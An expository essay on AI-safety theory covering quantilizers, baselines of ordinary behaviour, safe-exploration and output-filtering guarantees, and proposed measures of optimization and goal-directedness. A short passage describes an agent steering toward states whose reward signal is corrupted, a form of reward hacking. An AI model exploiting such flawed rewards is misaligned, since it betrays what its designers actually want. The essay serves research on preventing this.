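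Taylor's post *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) treats the utility function as an estimate that is accurate on average for ordinary actions but may be badly wrong for unusual ones. The agent can also do nothing, which has a utility of 0, so it should act only if the best quantilizer's guaranteed utility is positive. In the hospital example, with q = 0.1, the guarantee is 7.2 if the average hidden loss when people act is at most 0.2. If that loss could be as high as 2, the guarantee falls to −10.8, and the designer would have to increase q or leave the robot in its dock. Inaction is therefore an option, but ordinary behaviour determines whether the agent should choose it.

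### Learning what is ordinary

Someone still has to specify ordinary behaviour or learn it from examples. Vika objected to baselines based on what should happen because they require human judgements about each new environment. Recordings of people at work can reduce this burden, but they may provide little information about rare disasters.

One commenter asked how anyone could estimate the safety of a base policy without running it many times, including its dangerous behaviours. Suppose a designer has records of 10,000 uneventful deliveries. With 95% confidence, the chance of a disaster per delivery is below about 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could therefore have a 3% chance of causing a disaster on each delivery. Showing that the base policy's rate is below one in a million would take about three million uneventful deliveries.

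The choice of examples can also build existing harms into the zero point. Suppose office workers wrongly reject 2% of insurance claims. A program that did the same would receive no penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might wrongly reject up to 20% if its utility function rewarded saving money.

*When to use quantilization* suggests a partial answer. People teaching an agent may forget to mention some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The insurance company should therefore include the harm from wrongful rejections in the utility function. The base distribution then has to protect only against harms that are both unmentioned and rare. This is sensible when people know what they are doing wrong, but it doesn't help with a common harm that nobody has noticed.

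Ordinary behaviour can also change in response to how people use it. A commenter on the same post gave the example of teachers who earn bonuses based on their students' test scores. If 3% of teachers merely teach to the test and a school hires at random from the best-scoring 10%, at most 30% of its hires will be teachers who do this. But if the bonus leads every teacher to teach to the test, the 3% figure no longer applies to the teachers the school is choosing from.

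### Long sequences of actions

An agent that stays close to ordinary behaviour at each step can still end up far from it. Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions, each time choosing from the top half of ordinary actions. Each decision can double an action's probability, so a particular sequence of 20 actions could become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. If a disaster requires one exact sequence that people would follow once in a million attempts, the robot could cause it almost every time.

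One solution is to quantilize only once, over complete policies. Choosing from the top half of all policies would at most double the chance of a disaster. Carey treats multi-step games this way, but the agent then has to rank complete policies before it starts.

The problem is also much smaller if the harm at each step depends only on the action taken at that step, because the bounds then add instead of multiplying. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, 20 choices from the top half have a total chance of at most 40 in a million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes an approach to repeated decisions that makes this kind of independence assumption. It gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy and concludes that quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization.

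*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Suppose 200 states appear to give a reward of at least 0.8, but ten of them are worth nothing. A maximizer might head straight for one of those ten. An agent that can choose at random among all 200 and stay in the state it picks earns at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average, because only a small share of the states that look good are bad. The guarantee can be much weaker if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling through states with low rewards.

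Even an agent that tries only to imitate people can drift away from what they do. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies programs that learn from demonstrations in which similar actions have been rounded to the same value. It constructs a task where the first action determines the state for the rest of the episode, so an early mistake affects every later step. In the worst case, the imitator's expected shortfall is at least proportional to

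H/n + Hε

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of demonstrations and ε is the rounding error. An episode twice as long doubles both terms. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second, so collecting more recordings can't make up for coarse ones.

### Trained models as base distributions

A trained model can itself serve as the base distribution, so the designer doesn't have to list ordinary actions. With a language model, the simplest method is to generate several responses and keep one that passes a test. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) keeps generating responses until an automatic score of how undesirable they are falls below a threshold. The designers calibrate this threshold in advance on example prompts, so the guarantee on tail risk depends on that calibration and on new prompts being similar to the examples.

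If one response in 20 passes, the method needs 20 attempts on average, and each acceptable response becomes 20 times as likely as it was under the original model. This is the quantilizer's factor of 1/q, with q = 0.05. The same factor applies to harmful responses that pass the filter. If the original model produces one of these once in 100,000 attempts, the filtered system could produce one in 5,000 answers. The filter can still make the system much safer overall by removing other harmful responses.

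*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a trained policy's probabilities more gradually. It multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy chooses a harmless action 90% of the time and one with a predicted cost of 1 the other 10%. With λ = 2, the costly action's probability falls to about 1.5%. If an episode goes over its cost budget, λ stays the same or rises for the next one.

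For any fixed history, raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost. This doesn't guarantee that the actual cost will fall or stay within the budget, because different actions lead to different situations. The model also predicts only the next step's cost, so it could miss the harm in dropping a vase from a tall building, as the one-step inaction baseline did.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps a trusted policy in reserve. A learning agent can try other actions as long as it could still hand over control to that policy without exceeding its cost budget. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to the highest expected cost, under any plausible model of the environment, of taking the action and then following the trusted policy. If the total exceeds the budget, the trusted policy takes over for good.

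Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 6. If the next action would use 1 and the trusted policy could then use up to 2, the total is 9 and the agent can proceed. If the trusted policy could use up to 4 after that action, the total is 11 and the agent has to hand over control first. This keeps the expected total within the budget, though a particular run can still exceed it. The guarantee depends on one of the agent's plausible models correctly describing the environment, and on the trusted policy being safe enough wherever it might have to take over.

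## Later measures of optimization and what they count as zero

All the baselines so far replace the agent's behavior with something else, such as random action, inaction or what a typical person would do. Daniel Filan has argued that comparisons like these can't define what an optimizer is. He considered definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap passes this test, because the water would spill without it, but Filan doesn't think it is an optimizer.

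*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that some real optimizers fail the test. It adapts a type of thought experiment in which someone freely decides to do something that a hidden backup would have made them do anyway. Suppose a thermostat keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees, and an identical spare takes over if the first one stops working. Removing the first thermostat makes no difference to the temperature, so by this test it isn't optimizing anything, even though it alone is controlling the temperature.

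### Reaching the same place from many starts

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* avoids this problem by leaving the system intact and varying where it starts. Flint defines a system as optimizing if it tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. The greenhouse qualifies, with or without the spare thermostat, because it returns to 20 degrees from a wide range of temperatures, even if someone briefly opens the door.

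A short program for finding the square root of 2 also qualifies. It repeatedly replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. If the first guess is 10, the next ones are 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44 and 1.41. If something changes the guess to 3 halfway through, the program still ends up at 1.41.

But this is true only of some starting points and disturbances. If the program starts from a negative number, it goes to −1.41, and if it starts from zero, it fails because it can't divide by zero. If a disturbance changes the 2 in the program's code to a 3, the program finds the square root of 3 instead. We therefore have to decide which starting points and disturbances to consider, much as we had to decide which outputs to average over.

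The choice matters even more if we want to measure optimization with a number. Suppose we count the program as successful when it gets within 0.01 of the right answer. If the starting guesses range from 0 to 10, the target takes up 1/500 of that range, which is about 9 bits. If they range from 0 to 1,000, it takes up 1/50,000, or nearly 16 bits. The program is the same in both cases, and it takes only six more steps to reach the target from the top of the larger range than from the top of the smaller one.

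Flint's definition also applies to whole systems, so it doesn't tell us how much an agent inside one achieved. At the dam, we can check whether the water returns to a safe level after heavy rain without asking what would have happened if nobody had written the control program. But if it does, the program, the operators or a well-placed spillway might be responsible. Flint asks separately whether we can distinguish the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. Many systems have no such division. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system by his definition, and Altair's forest fire probably is too, since the forest burns down wherever the fire starts.

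### Six requirements for a score

Matt MacDermott and a co-author looked for a score that uses the sizes of utilities as well as their order. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (May 2023), they tried measuring the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with the worst outcome's utility set to zero. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, and the agent gets the best one. The share is 4/7, so the agent scores −log₂(4/7), or about 0.81 bits.

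The score has a strange flaw, because it depends on how bad the worst outcome is even if that outcome is impossible. In this example, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 changes the share to 1,004/3,007 and raises the score to 1.58 bits, almost exactly what Yudkowsky's measure would give. The post claims, by contrast, that adding an impossible and terrible outcome can make the score as low as we like.

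In August, *Optimisation Measures* set out what a good score would have to do. Let p be the default probability distribution over outcomes, and pₐ the distribution that results from action a. The score depends on p, pₐ and the utility function u, and should meet six formal requirements:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in the probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump |
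| Invariance under positive scaling | Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a constant to every utility leaves the score unchanged |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that does as well as the default scores zero |
| Strict monotonicity | An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score |
| Convex-linearity | A mixture of two results scores the corresponding average of their scores |

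A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should provide insight that we couldn't easily get from the utility function itself, as Shannon's measure of information does for probabilities.

The six formal requirements are compatible with each other, but together they leave almost nothing for the seventh. Convex-linearity means that the score must be an average of separate scores for each outcome. Strict monotonicity means that these outcome scores must rank every possible gamble in the same order as the original utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero point and unit. The outcome scores are therefore just the utilities again on another scale, and the fourth requirement fixes the zero point at the default's expected utility. This gives

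score = k × (expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p)

where k is positive and can depend on p and u but not on the action.

MacDermott and his co-author considered this moderately strong evidence that no measure could meet all seven requirements. It isn't a proof, because some subtle choice of k might be interesting. Mennen's 2012 correction is very close to one of these scores. If each output leads to a definite outcome and p gives every output equal weight, setting k to 1 divided by the standard deviation produces exactly his formula. It meets the six requirements except where the standard deviation is zero.

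The theorem puts no restrictions on the default, p. This default could come from random outputs, inaction or what the neighbours would have done, and the same formula would follow with a different zero point. So the result narrows down how to compare an action with a baseline, but not which baseline to use.

### One example, three scores

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which scores an action by the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well, gives up convex-linearity. *Optimisation Measures* uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the disturbance from p to another distribution p′:

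D(p, p′) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/p′(x))

An action that makes things worse gets a negative score, and the size of that score is the smallest disturbance that would return expected utility to its starting level.

Take the same three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, with a default probability of 1/3 each. One action always produces the outcome worth 3. Another has an even chance of producing 0 or 4. The post uses this example to show that Yudkowsky's measure violates strict monotonicity:

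| Result | Expected utility | Yudkowsky, bits | Garrabrant, bits | Mennen, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 | −0.20 |

Yudkowsky's measure ranks the gamble first and the safe action last, the reverse of their order by expected utility. The other two measures match the expected-utility order. Garrabrant's score for the safe action is the smallest divergence from the default among distributions that average at least 3. The closest such distribution gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the score is 0.14 bits.

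Garrabrant's measure gives an infinite score to an action that always produces the best outcome. The only distribution that does as well puts all its probability on that outcome, and its divergence from the default is infinite. So an agent can score infinitely many bits by reliably getting the best of three things. Swapping p and p′ in the formula would give a more sensible 1.58 bits, and the post says that other measures of disturbance are possible.

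All of these scores depend on the default. If the outcome worth 3 would have happened anyway, the safe action scores zero on both Yudkowsky's measure and Garrabrant's, and Mennen's score is zero divided by zero.

One reader questioned whether expected utility should determine the order. Someone who wants to maximize their income might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, yet it seems odd to conclude that the robbery took less optimization. The reply was that a measure could reasonably track how hard something is to achieve, but that we might also want to give credit only for useful results. An agent isn't very impressive by its own standards if it pulls off a difficult robbery for less than it could have earned from a menial job.

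### What a better forecaster would see

If optimization means pushing the world into improbable states, how much an agent optimizes seems to depend on what the observer can predict. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* points out that astronomers can predict an asteroid's path years in advance, and that a powerful enough predictor would not have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX. By that predictor's estimates, Elon Musk would not have pushed the world into an improbable state.

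A reply in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows how a default distribution gets around this. Suppose someone builds a robot to tidy a room, and thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. It gets the same score even if the builder was certain it would succeed, because the 1 in 2,048 is the chance without the robot. Learning more about the room could even raise the score, to 12 bits if that chance turned out to be 1 in 4,096.

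A later comment in the same discussion suggested replacing the imagined world with a controlled experiment, in which we record what happens to a messy room with the robot and then without it. This works for a tidying robot, but it again uses the agent's absence as the baseline, so it has the same problem as the thermostat with a spare. If a second robot would have tidied the room, the first scores almost nothing.

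### Predicting a mouse that wants cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) asked how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by supposing that it acts at random. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

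This requires a prediction of how an agent with that goal would behave, including one that isn't very good at achieving it. For each level of expected utility the agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible. In a single decision, these policies choose option d with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of d)

At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β increases, the policy chooses the best option more and more often, and negative values of β favour the worst. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, picks the β that best predicts what the agent actually does. For a decision with n options,

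MEG = average log-probability of the agent's choices under the best β − log(1/n)

The last term is the log-probability that a uniformly random policy would assign to each choice.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

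| What the mouse does | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Turns at random | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese half the time, just as a random mouse would. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the prediction's accuracy with respect to β is the agent's expected utility minus the predicted policy's. At β = 0, the predicted policy is random, so for this mouse the slope is zero. The accuracy curve has only one peak, so β = 0 gives the most accurate prediction and the mouse scores zero. The same argument applies to any policy with the same expected utility as random play, and inaction scores zero only if it meets that condition.

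Random output is therefore the zero point again, but it serves only as a rival prediction of the agent's behaviour, so nobody has to imagine the damage that random choices would cause. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG stays the same if we add a constant to the utilities or multiply them all by the same nonzero number, which avoids one of Altair's worries from 2012. For example, a car that avoids a crash doesn't look more goal-directed if we make the crash a thousand times worse.

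His parked car is still a problem. Suppose a car has ten possible control signals, nine of which cause equally bad crashes while the tenth keeps it still. A car that always sends the tenth gets the maximum score, log 10 = 2.30, for pursuing the goal of not crashing. This is reasonable if a driver is choosing the signal, but not if the handbrake is stuck. We could exclude the stuck car because it isn't making a decision, but we would have to do so before applying MEG, which assumes that we have already decided which variables to treat as decisions. The score also depends on how we list the options, since the random policy gives each one an equal chance.

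A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants a signed score could make it negative when the agent does worse than random.

The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where the agent has to reach a goal without the wind blowing it off a cliff. The more often an agent replaced its best action with a random one, the lower it scored. Optimal agents also scored lower for pursuing the true goal when they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, because success is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for the goal when more policies do well. But when the researchers searched over many possible goals, the scores stayed high, because an agent that always headed for the nearest goal squares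 looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

### Whether the answer is objective

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. If the goal can be about the agent's own actions, every agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because its goal can be defined as doing whatever it does. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. If we consider the wrong variables, a strongly goal-directed agent can get a low score. They conclude that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not necessarily a lack of goals.

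Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets any, so searching looks the same as wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think whether this mouse counts as goal-directed may depend on how we formalize the case.

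If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, however, every policy earns as much as a random one, so the formula gives every mouse a score of zero. Some of the mice may still have wanted to reach the black hole, but zero is the right score for a measure of evidence, because we couldn't tell from their behaviour whether they did.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and these goals lead to the same behaviour until the mouse is offered another food, such as an olive. We could test this by moving the mouse to grids with other foods, but we would have to choose which grids to use. Flint's definition has the same difficulty, because we have to choose which starting points to consider.

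Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss two mice that each base their moves on what they expect the other to do. A mouse that heads away from the cheese might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Existing methods for modelling such interactions quickly become impractical to compute as the number of possible strategies grows.

### What became of Altair's account

Altair returned to the problem in two drafts in 2023. By then he had dropped utilities and used only an ordering of states, since a rolling ball can move towards some states without having preferences about gambles. He kept Yudkowsky's score, with an observer's probabilities for the states, and called it *absolute optimization*. His *relative optimization* is the absolute score of the final state minus that of the starting state, so a system scores zero if it ends up no higher in the ordering than it began.

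Some systems move up the ordering by default. To allow for this, Altair (2023) proposed *counterfactual optimization* in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*. This measure subtracts the average relative optimization over all possible starting conditions or a sample of them.

This approach can contradict Flint's definition. Suppose a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the rim, gaining 3 bits each time. Flint would call this an optimizing system because the marble reaches the bottom from a wide range of starting points. But if Altair averages over every point on the rim, the average is also 3 bits, so each run scores zero. For the bowl to score above zero, he would have to include other starting conditions in the average, such as a marble on a flat table.

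Altair thought counterfactual optimization would help with bottle caps. A commenter was surprised, because they thought the problem with a bottle cap was that it isn't robust and may no longer keep the water in if its surroundings change. Altair's draft treats robustness separately, using the example of a glider gun, a pattern in Conway's Game of Life that keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. He proposed flipping each cell of the board in turn, running the game for 1,000 generations and counting the gliders. He expected most flips either to make no difference or to stop nearly all glider production, but he hadn't run the experiment.

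He suggested a similar test for finding an optimizer. If changing a group of cells destroys the optimization, the optimizer is probably in those cells. Demski had suspected that we need to detect an agent before we can imagine the world without it, and this test might be a way to detect one. Altair noted that the test could wrongly identify some empty cells as part of the optimizer, because changing them could create a pattern that flies across the board and wrecks the gun, much as an asteroid might. The test could also miss an optimizer that has a backup. If a spare gun started up whenever the first one failed, changing the first gun's cells would make little difference, as with the greenhouse thermostat.

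*some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, from a 2024 research programme that Altair took part in, argues that an ordering isn't enough when chance is involved. If one agent always reaches the second-best of three states, and another has an even chance of reaching the best or the worst, the ordering alone doesn't determine which did better. The post suggests running a reference agent in the same environment to get probabilities for the states, then using Altair's bits as values. The reference agent could be one that always takes a null action, so the 2012 question of how to represent an idle agent returns, even though the ordering doesn't involve an agent.

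Altair now runs Dovetail, a research group on the theory of agents. Its wiki page *Optimization*, which was online by October 2025, defines an optimizing system as one "whose trajectory is going up a given state ordering". The page measures changes in bits only if the states have probabilities, and calls something an "optimizer" only when the optimization can be traced to a particular region. In *About this wiki*, Altair says he was at first the wiki's only writer, and asks readers to treat its statements about optimization as the group's opinion. The group also studies what agents must contain. A talk by Santiago Cifuentes, announced in *upcoming dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, extends a result that sufficiently general agents contain models of the world.

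The toolbox draft and the wiki page neither withdraw nor repeat Altair's objection to random output. Their definitions don't involve outputs, so the question of how to treat outputs hardly arises. But averaging over all possible starting conditions is a much more drastic randomization than the one he rejected. If the system includes a car and its driver, random control signals leave both intact, whereas nearly all random arrangements of their atoms contain neither.
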